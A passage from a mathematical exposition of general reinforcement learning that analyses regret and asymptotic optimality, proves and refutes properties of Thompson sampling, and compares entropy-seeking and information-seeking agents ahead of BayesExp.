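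Suppose $\gamma_t = 1/((t+1)\ln^2(t+1))$. When $t$ is large, about half of the weight remaining at step $t$ lies beyond step $t^2$, so the steps from $t$ to $2t$ matter little. Suppose also that the agent pulls the bad arm from step $2^{n^2}$ through step $2^{n^2+1}-1$, for $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, and the good arm at all other steps. The value gap is about 0.09 at the start of the fifth run of bad pulls, near step 33.6 million, and about 0.04 at the start of the tenth, and it continues to shrink. But at the end of every run, the agent has pulled the bad arm in more than half of all steps.

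### The converse is false

Sublinear regret does not imply asymptotic optimality in mean. Leike and colleagues show this with the agent from an earlier section that pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Under geometric discounting, this bandit is recoverable and the first premise holds. The agent has logarithmic regret but is not asymptotically optimal in mean.

Leike notes that the example does not rule out weak asymptotic optimality. The agent is weakly optimal, which raises the question of whether weak optimality is closer to what sublinear regret requires.

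### Weak asymptotic optimality is also enough

Leike and colleagues state their theorem only for optimality in mean. The extension that follows uses their proof but is not their result.

Let $g_t = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[\Delta_t]$ be the expected value gap at step $t$. Let $\rho_t$ be the largest difference that earlier behaviour can make to the expected optimal value at step $t$. Recoverability means that $\rho_t$ goes to zero. The three steps that bounded $D_t$ show that $D_t \le g_t + \rho_t$. If the identity starts at $t_0 = 1$ and $\pi_m$ again switches to the optimal policy after step $m$, then

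$$R_m \le \sum_{t=1}^{m} b_t\,(g_t + \rho_t) + \frac{\Gamma_{m+1}}{\gamma_m}\,\rho_{m+1} .$$

Suppose that no weight $b_t$ exceeds some number $B$. The sum of the weights is then at most $Bm$, so $\Gamma_{m+1}/\gamma_m$ is at most $(B-1)m$, and all terms with $\rho$ together grow more slowly than $m$. What remains is at most

$$B\sum_{t=1}^{m} g_t .$$

If $\pi$ is weakly asymptotically optimal, the running average of its gap goes to zero with probability 1. Since the gap never exceeds 1, the expectation of this average also goes to zero, and the sum of the $g_t$ grows more slowly than $m$, so the regret is sublinear. The argument covers geometric, subgeometric and quadratic discounting because the weights are bounded for all three discount functions in the table.

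For example, Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal agent, which explores in random bursts, has sublinear regret under geometric discounting in every recoverable environment of a countable deterministic class.

Some discount functions satisfy the theorem's first premise but have unbounded weights $b_t$. For example, suppose the discount weight stays constant for a block of $n$ steps and then halves, with $n$ growing by 1 from each block to the next. Then $b_t$ is 0 inside every block and $n+1$ at the start of block $n$, for $n \ge 2$. In a recoverable environment with a long horizon, an agent cannot have large gaps only at the starts of blocks, because the next few steps carry only a small part of the remaining weight. If the expected gap is $\eta$ at the start of a late block, it stays above roughly $\eta/2$ for about the next $\eta n$ steps. Large gaps at a non-vanishing share of block starts,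 weighted by block length, would therefore keep the running average from going to zero. So weak optimality is enough here as well.

For geometric and subgeometric discounting, the same calculation also gives a lower bound on regret. Comparing the agent with the optimal policy $\pi^{*}_{\mu}$ instead of $\pi_m$ shows that

$$R_m \ge \sum_{t=1}^{m} b_t\,(g_t - \rho_t) - \frac{\Gamma_{m+1}}{\gamma_m} .$$

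The last term grows more slowly than $m$ for these two discount functions, and their weights equal 1 or tend to 1. Combined with the upper bound, this means that in a recoverable environment

$$\frac{R_m}{m} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} g_t \to 0 .$$

In the long run, the regret per step equals the time-average of the expected gap, so regret is sublinear exactly when this average goes to zero. Each of the four notions of asymptotic optimality implies this, but none of them is necessary. For example, a bandit agent could pull the bad arm at every step that is a power of two and, with probability $1/n$, also throughout the block from step $2^n$ to step $2^{n+1}-1$. The guaranteed bad pulls at powers of two rule out optimality in mean and in probability, and the blocks rule out weak optimality. Strong optimality fails too, because it implies the others. The expected share of bad pulls still goes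 to zero, so the regret is sublinear.

### No rate of convergence

The theorem gives no rate at which regret per step goes to zero. The bound in the lemma contains the step $t_0$ after which $D_t$ stays below $\varepsilon$. The premises guarantee that this step exists, but it depends on the environment, the agent and $\varepsilon$, and can be arbitrarily late.

Regret can grow almost linearly even for a strongly optimal agent in a bandit. For example, an agent might pull the arm worth 0 with probability $1/\ln t$ at each step $t \ge 3$, independently of earlier steps, and otherwise pull the arm worth 1. Its value gap is at most $1/\ln t$, which goes to zero. Its expected regret is about 79,000 after a million steps, or 7.9% of the steps, and about 5.1% of the steps after a billion. Choosing a probability that goes to zero more slowly can make regret per step fall arbitrarily slowly.

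For some countable classes, no agent has a sublinear regret bound common to all environments, so a better agent does not always help. In one class from an earlier section, a finite string of actions determines which action gives reward 1 at each step. The optimal value is always 1, so every environment in the class is recoverable, and the agent that repeats the last correct action has bounded regret in each. But by the earlier counting argument, every policy has an expected regret of at least $m/2$ after $m$ steps in some environment of the class. Leike and colleagues describe their result as a bound on worst-case regret, but it holds for each environment separately, not uniformly over the class.

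Deriving a rate for regret from the bound on $R_m$ in terms of $g_t$ and $\rho_t$ would require additional assumptions that specify how fast the agent's expected gap shrinks and how fast the environment allows recovery.

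## Thompson sampling

A Bayes-optimal agent may never test a hypothesis that has little weight in its posterior. A Thompson sampling agent instead draws one environment at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. It therefore keeps testing every environment that retains some weight, at least by following that environment's optimal policy.

### The algorithm

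In the version of Leike and colleagues, the agent repeats two operations:

1. At step $t$, draw an environment $\rho$ with probability $w(\rho \mid h_{<t})$.
2. Follow $\pi^{*}_{\rho}$, an optimal policy for $\rho$, for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.

The designer fixes the tolerances $\varepsilon_t$ in advance, so the length of each commitment depends only on the time. Leike and colleagues let the tolerances decrease to zero. A constant tolerance such as 1/2 is safer, for a reason explained after the proof, and the examples below use it unless otherwise noted.

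The agent in the earlier example can choose a safe action, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, or a risky one, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 in $\nu_1$ and 0.3 in $\nu_2$. After one success and one failure with the risky action, the posterior weight of $\nu_1$ is 0.3. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a Thompson sampling agent commits for 14 steps at a time, so with probability 0.3 it now takes the risky action 14 times. If $\nu_1$ is true, a typical result is 13 successes and one failure, which multiplies the odds of $\nu_1$ by $3^{13}/7 \approx 228{,}000$. If $\nu_2$ is true, the trial lowers expected reward by 4.2 compared with the safe action, and a typical result makes another such trial extremely unlikely.

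When the agent samples an environment, it takes action $a$ with probability $\sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,\pi^{*}_{\nu}(a \mid h)$. It averages over optimal policies, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent averages over environments. Leike and colleagues point out that this rule needs no explicit rewards, only a mapping from each environment to a policy.

### Origins, and the length of the commitment

William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for bandits. Malcolm Strens applied it to MDPs in 2000, without a theoretical analysis. He suggested keeping each draw for one episode, or for about as many steps as the agent needs to plan ahead. Leike and colleagues follow the second suggestion.

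Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun introduced the method to general reinforcement learning in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008), which a journal published in 2010. They look for the single agent that differs least, in expected relative entropy, from the specialised agent that would suit the unknown environment. The solution is to draw a new environment from the posterior at every step, treating the agent's own past actions as interventions that carry no evidence. Ortega and Braun prove that the action probabilities converge with probability 1 to those of the right specialised agent, under three assumptions:

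- The agent considers only finitely many environments.
- The log-likelihood ratio between the true environment and any other stays within a fixed distance of its mean, with high probability, whichever policies the agent follows and whichever time steps one counts. They compare this condition, called boundedness, to ergodicity.
- If another environment looks like the true one under the true environment's policy, its own policy converges to that policy. They call this consistency.

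Leike and colleagues call the last two assumptions arguably quite strong. Taken literally, the boundedness assumption excludes even the risky action above. If $\nu_1$ is true, each success adds 1.10 to the log-likelihood ratio and each failure subtracts 1.95. After 10,000 trials, the log-likelihood ratio has a mean of about 7,900 and a standard deviation of about 91. The standard deviation keeps growing, which violates the assumption but is harmless because the mean is so much larger.

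Drawing at every step also makes an agent unlikely to finish exploration that must last for a whole horizon. In the earlier class, the agent has to walk a path without reward for $H_t(0.1)$ steps to find out whether it is open. Suppose that half of the posterior weight lies on environments with an open path. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.95$, the path takes 45 steps, so an agent that draws at every step must draw an open-path environment 45 times in a row, which has probability $2^{-45}$. An agent that commits to each draw for 14 steps needs only four such draws in a row, which have probability 1/16.

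Under the subgeometric discount, the path takes about 52 steps at $t = 100$ and more later, so drawing at every step can prevent asymptotic optimality. If $\nu_\infty$, where the path never opens, has prior weight 1/2, the probability of ever completing a walk that starts after step 100 is less than $10^{-14}$, so if the path opens at step 100, the agent will almost certainly never discover it. With commitments of $H_t(1/2)$ steps, four draws in a row are enough to complete the walk at any $t$.

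### Good, overestimating and underestimating environments

Leike explains why the method works by sorting the environments that the agent might draw into three groups.

The optimal policy for a good environment is also nearly optimal in the true environment $\mu$, so drawing a good environment does no harm. The good environments always include $\mu$, whose posterior weight does not go to zero, so the agent never stops drawing from them.

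An overestimating environment predicts more reward than the agent can get in $\mu$. If the agent follows that environment's optimal policy, it receives less reward than predicted, and the environment loses posterior weight. In the example above, $\nu_1$ overestimates when $\nu_2$ is true, because it predicts a reward of 0.9 per risky action and the agent receives 0.3.

An underestimating environment has a lower optimal value than $\mu$. Its optimal policy may produce exactly the rewards it predicts, so the agent may learn nothing from drawing it. For example, if $\nu_1$ is true, the optimal policy for $\nu_2$ takes the safe action and receives 0.6, as $\nu_2$ predicts. The agent gets evidence against $\nu_2$ by drawing good environments, whose policies obtain more reward than is possible in $\nu_2$.

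Leike says this argument is not too hard to make precise for deterministic environments. In stochastic environments, lower-than-expected rewards can also be due to chance, so the published proof uses probability distributions over whole futures instead.

### Why the value gap vanishes at each draw

Let $\pi$ be the Thompson sampling policy with tolerances that decrease to zero, and let $h$ be the history at the time $t$ of a draw. For two environments $\nu$ and $\rho$ and a policy $\sigma$, let $D_n(\nu^{\sigma}, \rho^{\sigma} \mid h)$ be the total variation distance over the next $n$ steps, which is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under $\nu$ and $\rho$ if the agent follows $\sigma$. Let $D_\infty$ be the same distance over the whole future.

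**The posterior converges.** Under the mixture $\xi$, the expected posterior weight of an environment after the next percept equals its present weight:

$$\sum_{e} \xi(e \mid ha)\; w(\nu \mid h)\,\frac{\nu(e \mid ha)}{\xi(e \mid ha)} = w(\nu \mid h) .$$

A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and a bounded martingale converges with probability 1. It also converges with probability 1 when $\mu$ generates the percepts, because $\xi$ gives every event at least $w(\mu)$ times its probability under $\mu$. The limits sum to 1, and the limit for $\mu$ is positive. Therefore, for any small $\delta$, finitely many environments hold more than $1-\delta$ of the weight at all late steps, and each of them keeps a weight of at least some $w_0 > 0$. We choose this set to include $\mu$ and call its members the lasting environments.

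**Forecasts under the agent's own policy become accurate.** Let

$$F(h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\, D_\infty(\nu^{\pi}, \xi^{\pi} \mid h)$$

be the expected distance between the mixture's forecast and that of an environment drawn from the posterior. Then

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[F] \le \frac{1}{w(\mu)}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}[F] = \frac{1}{w(\mu)} \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\bigl[D_\infty(\nu^{\pi}, \xi^{\pi} \mid h)\bigr] .$$

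Each expectation on the right goes to zero by the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, because $\nu$ itself generates the data. The expectation of $F$ therefore goes to zero too. A lasting environment $\rho$ has weight at least $w_0$, so its forecast differs from the mixture's by at most $F/w_0$ and from $\mu$'s by at most $2F/w_0$.

**Forecasts under each lasting policy become accurate.** The agent's forecast mixes the forecasts for all the policies it might draw. Errors for different policies don't cancel in this mixture, because a history also records the actions. Suppose that one policy takes $\alpha$, for which the probability of a reward is 0.2 higher under $\mu$ than under $\rho$, and another takes $\beta$, for which it is 0.2 lower. If the agent draws both equally often, the overall probability of a reward is the same under $\mu$ and $\rho$, but the probability that the agent takes $\alpha$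 and receives a reward differs.

In general, consider a sequence $x$ of actions and percepts over the next $n = H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps. Write $\pi^{*}_{\sigma}(x)$ for the probability of its actions under the optimal policy for an environment $\sigma$, and $\mu(x)$ and $\rho(x)$ for the probabilities of its percepts given these actions. Then

$$\mu^{\pi}(x \mid h) - \rho^{\pi}(x \mid h) = \sum_{\sigma} w(\sigma \mid h)\,\pi^{*}_{\sigma}(x)\,\bigl[\mu(x) - \rho(x)\bigr] .$$

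The bracket is the same in every term, so all the terms have the same sign and none can cancel. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences over all $x$, and therefore

$$D_n(\mu^{\pi}, \rho^{\pi} \mid h) = \sum_{\sigma} w(\sigma \mid h)\, D_n\bigl(\mu^{\pi^{*}_{\sigma}}, \rho^{\pi^{*}_{\sigma}} \mid h\bigr) .$$

The left-hand side is at most $2F/w_0$, so the distance on the right is at most $2F/w_0^2$ for the policy of any lasting environment $\sigma$.

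**The drawn policy is nearly optimal.** Two environments that differ by at most $D_n$ over the next $n$ steps give a policy values that differ by at most $D_n + \varepsilon_t$, because the later steps carry at most a share $\varepsilon_t$ of the weight. Let $\eta = \varepsilon_t + 2F/w_0^2$. For a lasting environment $\rho$,

$$V^{*}_{\mu} \;\le\; V^{\pi^{*}_{\mu}}_{\rho} + \eta \;\le\; V^{*}_{\rho} + \eta \;\le\; V^{\pi^{*}_{\rho}}_{\mu} + 2\eta .$$

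The first and last inequalities use the accuracy of the forecasts for $\pi^{*}_{\mu}$ and $\pi^{*}_{\rho}$. The middle one holds because no policy does better in $\rho$ than the optimal policy for $\rho$.

The agent draws a lasting environment with probability above $1-\delta$, and its actions after the commitment affect its value by at most $\varepsilon_t$, so its gap at the draw is at most $2\eta + \delta + \varepsilon_t$. Since $\delta$ was arbitrary, the gap goes to zero in probability, and hence in mean.

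### What can go wrong between draws

The 2016 theorem makes the stronger claim that the expected gap goes to zero at every step, including those in the middle of a commitment. Its proof assumes that, from any such step, the agent might still follow the policy of any lasting environment. But the actions since the last draw may already show which environment the agent drew. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows this by writing out the policy step by step. Its formula reweights each environment by how probable that environment's optimal policy makes the actions taken since the draw.

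An example, which does not come from the literature, shows that the theorem can fail there. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_t = 1/(t+1)^2$, so that a commitment around step one million lasts 263 steps. There are two environments, $\mu$ and $\rho$, each with prior weight 1/2. From about step 1,000 onwards, the following happens in every commitment period:

- At the first step the agent chooses a door. The left door pays 1/2. The right door pays 1 with probability $1/2 + d$ in $\mu$ and $1/2 - d$ in $\rho$, and otherwise 0.
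- The rest of the first half pays nothing.
- In the second half, every action behind the right door pays 1 in both environments. Behind the left door, a plain button pays 1/2 in both, while a red button pays 1 in $\mu$ and 0 in $\rho$.

At the start of a period, the second half has very little discount weight, so with $d = 10/t$ the slightly better first reward makes the left door optimal in $\rho$. If the agent draws $\rho$, it goes left and presses the plain button. If it draws $\mu$, it goes right and never sees the buttons. The only evidence comes from the first reward behind the right door, and around step one million its probability is 0.50001 in one environment and 0.49999 in the other. This difference shrinks so fast that all future evidence together will probably shift the log-odds by less than 0.1.

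Suppose that $\mu$ is true. The agent keeps drawing $\rho$ about half the time, and then receives 1/2 instead of 1 throughout the second half of the period. Its gap at the draws goes to zero, but its gap during most of these second halves is close to 1/2. It therefore loses about 1/8 of a reward per step forever, even though $\mu$ is recoverable because the choice of door does not affect the best reward available later.

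A constant tolerance avoids this failure, by an argument adapted from the 2016 proof. With $\varepsilon_t = 1/2$, one commitment covers only half of the remaining weight, but $k$ commitments in a row cover all but $2^{-k}$ of it. The agent draws the same lasting environment $k$ times in a row with a probability that does not vanish, because an environment's posterior weight is unlikely to fall far on data it generates. So the forecasts for each lasting policy become accurate over an arbitrarily large share of the weight, and the expected loss during a commitment goes to zero.

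The gap at a draw is the expected loss in the current commitment, plus at most half the expected gap at the next draw. Applying this repeatedly shows that the gap at the draws goes to zero. At every step of a commitment, more than half of the weight from the last draw remains, so the expected gap at that step is less than twice the expected gap at the draw. Thompson sampling with a constant tolerance is therefore asymptotically optimal in mean at every step, in every countable class and for every discount function with positive weights.

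### Sublinear regret

The regret theorem implies that Thompson sampling with a constant tolerance has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class if the discount function meets the theorem's conditions. Leike and colleagues state this corollary for tolerances that decrease to zero, but the example with the doors contradicts that version. Their conclusion that every countable class of recoverable environments is learnable still holds, because it follows from the constant-tolerance version.

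### Failure of strong optimality

Leike and colleagues use a small class of environments to show that Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. In $\nu_\infty$ the agent starts at home, where $\beta$ gives reward 1/2 and $\alpha$ leads to a side room without reward. From the side room, $\beta$ leads straight home and $\alpha$ leads home by a detour one step longer, and neither route gives any reward. For each $k$, the class also contains an environment $\nu_k$ that is identical to $\nu_\infty$ until step $k$. After that, taking $\alpha$ twice in a row from home leads to a state that gives reward 1 at every step.

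Let $\nu_\infty$ be the true environment and $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent cannot rule out $\nu_k$ until it takes two $\alpha$s in a row after step $k$. Until then, the posterior weight of $\nu_k$ is at least its prior weight, so with probability 1 the agent eventually draws one of the $\nu_k$ and tries the path. It can then rule out every $\nu_k$ in which the path would already have been open, but infinitely many others remain, so the agent keeps exploring forever.

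Consider the agent in the side room, after the first $\alpha$. The best action is $\beta$, which has value

$$V^{*}_{\nu_\infty} = (1-\gamma)\left(0 + \frac{\gamma}{2} + \frac{\gamma^2}{2} + \dots\right) = \frac{\gamma}{2} = 0.45 .$$

But the agent has committed to the optimal policy for the drawn environment, and that policy takes $\alpha$ again. The policy's value is at most $\gamma^2/2 = 0.405$, so the gap to the optimal value is at least $(\gamma - \gamma^2)/2 = 0.045$. This gap occurs infinitely often with probability 1.

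These explorations can be extremely rare. Suppose $\nu_\infty$ has prior weight 1/2 and each $\nu_k$ has prior weight $2^{-(k+1)}$. If the agent explores at step 10, the remaining $\nu_k$ have a total posterior weight of about 0.001. If it follows each draw for seven steps, the next exploration comes about 7,000 steps later on average. After an exploration at step 7,000, the expected wait is about $2^{7000}$ draws.

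The failure depends on the agent's commitment to its draw, because if it drew again in the side room, it would usually draw $\nu_\infty$ and go home. Leike expects that drawing at every step can achieve strong optimality under strong assumptions on the discount function, but considers it very inefficient in practice.

*Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes* (Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal, 2024) proves such a result for a much narrower class. The agent discounts geometrically and samples a parameter from its posterior at every step. The environments are MDPs that differ only in this parameter, which has finitely many possible values, though the MDPs may have infinitely many states. The result requires, roughly, that the data keep distinguishing the parameter values and that the transition densities stay above a positive bound, which rules out traps. The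 expected value gap then shrinks exponentially. Under mild further conditions, the gap also goes to zero with probability 1, and the posterior weight of the true parameter goes to 1.

### Weak optimality

Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal, and there seems to be no published answer. In the example with the doors, it is not weakly asymptotically optimal for some tolerances that decrease to zero, because the gap stays large for a fixed share of the time. For a constant tolerance of 1/2, the answer depends on the discount function.

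The result is again negative under the quadratic discount. The horizon $H_t(1/2)$ equals $t$, so each commitment lasts as long as the agent's age when it begins. In a modified version of the previous class, home still gives reward 1/2, but the agent must take $\alpha$ for half its current age, without reward, before an open path gives reward 1. The agent explores infinitely often with probability 1, as before. By the time each exploration ends, it has taken up a third of the agent's life and raised the running average of the gap to at least 1/36. Lattimore and Hutter found the same obstacle for deterministic agents.

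Under geometric and subgeometric discounting, the agent is weakly optimal. By the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, its forecasts become accurate with probability 1 for every environment whose posterior weight does not vanish. The gap at the draws therefore goes to zero with probability 1, and so does the expected average gap during the following commitment. Actual gaps can be larger after an unlucky draw, but each commitment is short compared with the time elapsed. A law of large numbers for martingales then shows that the running average of the gap goes to zero.

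### The price compared with Bayes-optimal behaviour

Asymptotic guarantees don't account for the reward an agent loses while learning, which can be large. Leike and colleagues describe a class of $n$ bandits with $n+1$ arms each. In every bandit, arm 1 gives a reward slightly below 1. In bandit $i$, arm $i+1$ gives a reward of 1 and the remaining arms give 0.

Let $n = 1{,}000$ with equal prior weights, let arm 1 give reward 0.96, and let $\gamma = 0.95$. The Bayes-optimal agent always pulls arm 1, because testing another arm has a value of at most about 0.95. The test succeeds with probability only 0.001 and otherwise gives no reward on that step. A Thompson sampling agent never pulls arm 1, because arm 1 is not the best arm in any of the bandits. It tries the other arms in random order until it finds the best one.

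Leike and colleagues count about $n/2$ wrong arms and give this number as the agent's regret over $n$ steps. They leave out the repeated pulls of each wrong arm: the algorithm stays with a drawn arm for the whole horizon, even if the first pull gives no reward. With a horizon of 14 steps, the agent loses about 7,000 rewards on average before it finds the best arm.

| | Bayes-optimal agent | Thompson sampling |
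|---|---|---|
| Value at the first step | 0.96 | 0.002 |
| Expected regret after 1,000 steps | 40 | about 964 |
| Expected regret after 1,000,000 steps | 40,000 | about 7,000 |

The Thompson sampling agent overtakes the other agent after about 175,000 steps, but its discounted value at the start is almost as low as possible.

Thompson sampling can also come arbitrarily close to the optimal initial value in the Bayesian mixture $\xi$ if the environment class contains $\xi$, as some classes do. The designer can then give $\xi$ a prior weight close to 1. Bayes' rule never changes this weight, because $\xi$ predicts exactly as the mixture does. The agent therefore almost always draws $\xi$ and follows the Bayes-optimal policy. The theorem still applies because the agent occasionally draws the other environments.

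Thompson sampling also neglects actions that are informative but never optimal. Suppose the bandits have one more arm, which gives no reward but shows which arm is best. Pulling it once would save the agent about 7,000 rewards on average, but the agent never does so because the arm is not optimal in any environment. Leike and colleagues cite work by Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári on the same weakness in linear bandits, where efficient exploration requires actions that the agent already knows to be suboptimal. Agents that explore for information gain would pull such an arm, but they also investigate parts of the environment they know to be poor in reward, which Thompson sampling avoids.

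### Scope of the theorem

The proof requires a countable class and a positive prior weight on the true environment, because it divides by $w(\mu)$ to bound $F$ and by $w_0^2$ in the step to individual policies. It gives no convergence rate, because neither the speed at which $F$ shrinks nor $w_0$ has a uniform bound over the class.

In return, optimality in mean needs no assumption about how fast the horizon grows, which makes the theorem easy to use elsewhere. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) applies it to games between learning agents, and Wyeth and colleagues extend that work. Suppose every player is asymptotically optimal in mean in a class of environments that contains the game together with the other players. Then the probability that each player plays a nearly best response goes to 1, even if the players don't know the game at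 first or that they have opponents.

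## Knowledge-seeking agents and BayesExp

A Thompson sampling agent takes only actions that are optimal in some environment it considers possible, so it never takes an action whose only benefit is information. Knowledge-seeking agents, by contrast, ignore reward and act only to learn how the environment works. BayesExp switches between a knowledge-seeking agent and a Bayes-optimal one, which makes it weakly asymptotically optimal.

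### Two ways to value knowledge

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent that needs no teacher to hand out rewards, because its only goal is to explore its world completely. This entropy-seeking agent looks for percepts that its own mixture $\xi$ considers improbable. Suppose it stands at history $h_{<t}$ and plans up to step $m$. Writing $e_{t:m}$ for the percepts from step $t$ to step $m$, it gives a policy $\pi$ the value

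$$V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{Ent}}(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}\bigl[-\log_2 \xi(e_{t:m} \mid h_{<t}\,a_{t:m}) \;\big|\; h_{<t}\bigr].$$

This is the expected surprise in bits. A percept with probability 1/2 has a surprise of one bit, and one with probability 1/8 has a surprise of three bits. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) also lists a variant that uses $-\xi$ instead of $-\log\xi$.

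Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced surprise with information gain. Their information-seeking agent gives $\pi$ the value

$$V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{IG}}(h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\!\left[\log_2 \frac{\nu(e_{t:m} \mid h_{<t}\,a_{t:m})}{\xi(e_{t:m} \mid h_{<t}\,a_{t:m})} \;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right].$$

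The expectation in each term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the forecasts of $\nu$ and $\xi$ under $\pi$. It is large if the mixture $\xi$ would predict badly if $\nu$ were the true environment. If the prior has finite entropy, $V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{IG}}$ also equals the amount by which the agent expects its posterior entropy to fall between steps $t$ and $m$.

A simple identity connects the two values. Inside the expectation, $-\log_2 \xi$ equals $\log_2(\nu/\xi)$ plus $-\log_2 \nu$. Averaging over the posterior gives

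$$V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{Ent}} = V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{IG}} + \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\bigl[-\log_2 \nu(e_{t:m} \mid h_{<t}\,a_{t:m}) \;\big|\; h_{<t}\bigr].$$

The last term is the noise that would remain even if the agent knew the environment. In deterministic environments it is zero, so both agents have the same objective.

### The fair coin

Suppose an agent can flip a coin or pull a lever. The coin is fair in every environment of the class. The lever always shows 0 in $\nu_1$, which has weight 0.9, and always shows 1 in $\nu_2$, which has weight 0.1.

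| Action | Surprise | Noise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Pull the lever | 0.47 bits | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |

The entropy-seeking agent flips the coin. Since the coin doesn't change the posterior, the agent faces the same choice at the next step and flips it again. Planning further ahead does not help, because flipping the coin for 100 steps yields 100 bits of surprise, while pulling the lever once in those 100 steps yields only 99.47. The agent therefore never finds out which environment it is in. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau compares this fault of his earlier agent to staring at a detuned television forever.

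The information-seeking agent with a horizon of one step pulls the lever at once. With a longer fixed horizon, it may pull the lever at any step before the horizon ends, because information gained later counts as much as information gained earlier. If it made a new plan of the same length at every step, it could put off pulling the lever forever. BayesExp avoids this by finishing each plan before making another.

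Noise can also accompany real information. In the earlier example, the risky action gives a reward more often than the safe one in $\nu_1$ and less often in $\nu_2$. With equal prior weights, the mixture assigns probability 0.6 to a reward for either action, so both have a surprise of 0.97 bits and the entropy-seeking agent is indifferent. But the risky action has an expected information gain of 0.30 bits, while the safe action has none.

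The expected information gain before each attempt is never negative, but the actual gain can be. After one success with the risky action, $\nu_1$ has weight 0.75 and the posterior has an entropy of 0.81 bits. A failure at the next attempt lowers the weight to 0.3 and raises the entropy to 0.88 bits, so the agent becomes less certain.

If the environment may end, the entropy-seeking agent can choose an uninformative action even without random percepts. Leike gives an example in which action $\alpha$ reveals the environment but yields a percept with probability 0.1, while $\beta$ reveals nothing and yields a percept with probability 0.5. If the calculation leaves out the probability that no percept arrives, $\alpha$ has a value of 0.43 and $\beta$ a value of 0.5, so the agent chooses $\beta$.

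### Learning about policies the agent does not follow

A Bayesian learner normally learns to predict only the results of its own policy. Orseau and colleagues proved that the information-seeking agent also learns to predict what would happen under other policies, which Leike calls learning off-policy. This agent doesn't have to balance exploration against reward, so it never rejects a promising experiment because of the reward it would lose.

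The idea of the proof is easiest to see for an agent that makes an $n$-step plan and completes it before making the next. Let the prior have finite entropy $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$, and let $V^{*}_{\mathrm{IG}}$ be the highest information-seeking value over $n$ steps.

1. Under the mixture, the expected information from all plans together is at most $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$, because the entropy of the posterior starts there and cannot fall below zero.
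2. The agent always chooses the most informative plan, so the information it expects from a plan is exactly $V^{*}_{\mathrm{IG}}$ at the start of that plan. These values therefore have a finite sum with probability 1 under the mixture. The mixture gives every event at least $w(\mu)$ times its true probability, so the sum is also finite with probability 1 in the true environment $\mu$, and $V^{*}_{\mathrm{IG}}$ goes to zero.
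3. No policy can offer more information than the best one. At the start of each plan, every policy $\pi$ therefore satisfies

$$w(\mu \mid h)\, \mathrm{KL}_n(\mu^{\pi}, \xi^{\pi} \mid h) \;\le\; V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{IG}}(h) \;\le\; V^{*}_{\mathrm{IG}}(h) .$$

The posterior weight of $\mu$ stays above some positive number, so the divergence goes to zero uniformly over all policies. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{0.35\,\mathrm{KL}_n}$ for a divergence in bits. If the divergence is 0.01 bits, the mixture's probability for any event in the next $n$ steps differs from the true probability by at most 0.06.

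The proof for Thompson sampling used a similar posterior average, with total variation distance in place of KL divergence. That average went to zero only under the agent's own policy, whereas the average here goes to zero even under the policy that maximizes it.

These forecasts start from the history the agent has reached. They don't cover events that no policy could bring about within $n$ steps, and the posterior may still divide its weight among environments that differ only in those events.

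### Why knowledge alone does not secure reward

An agent that can predict the result of every policy could choose the best one, but the information-seeking agent has no reason to do so. Suppose one bandit arm always gives a reward of 1. A second arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 in one environment and 0.2 in the other, and otherwise 0. Each pull of the second arm has a positive expected information gain, because no finite number of pulls makes the agent certain which environment it is in. The first arm has an expected information gain of zero, so the agent pulls the second arm forever. If the second arm's reward probability is 0.1, the value gap is always 0.9.

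*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes both knowledge-seeking agents as strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of deterministic computable environments. This does not contradict the 2011 theorem that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in that class, because the theorem concerns reward, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent's value measures knowledge. Orseau says in his MIRI interview that knowledge-seeking unites epistemic rationality (having true beliefs) with instrumental rationality (achieving one's goals). To be asymptotically optimal for reward, the agent needs to combine its exploration with another policy.

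### From random bursts to directed exploration

The burst-exploring agent of 2011, which interrupts its normal policy at random times to choose actions by coin toss, was an early combination of this kind. Lattimore and Hutter expected that adding similar exploration to AIXI would make it weakly asymptotically optimal too.

BayesExp removes three drawbacks of the bursts. First, they work only in deterministic environments, where a single unexpected percept refutes a hypothesis, whereas no finite series of coin flips can refute a hypothesis about a coin's bias. Second, their actions are random, so an agent that must follow a path for 45 steps to learn something rarely reaches the end. Third, they become rarer over time but never stop, even if nothing remains to be learned.

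Lattimore and Hutter proved their theorem for geometric discounting and expected it to extend to horizons that grow at most like $\log t$. BayesExp covers almost any horizon that grows more slowly than $t$, in both deterministic and stochastic environments.

### The BayesExp algorithm

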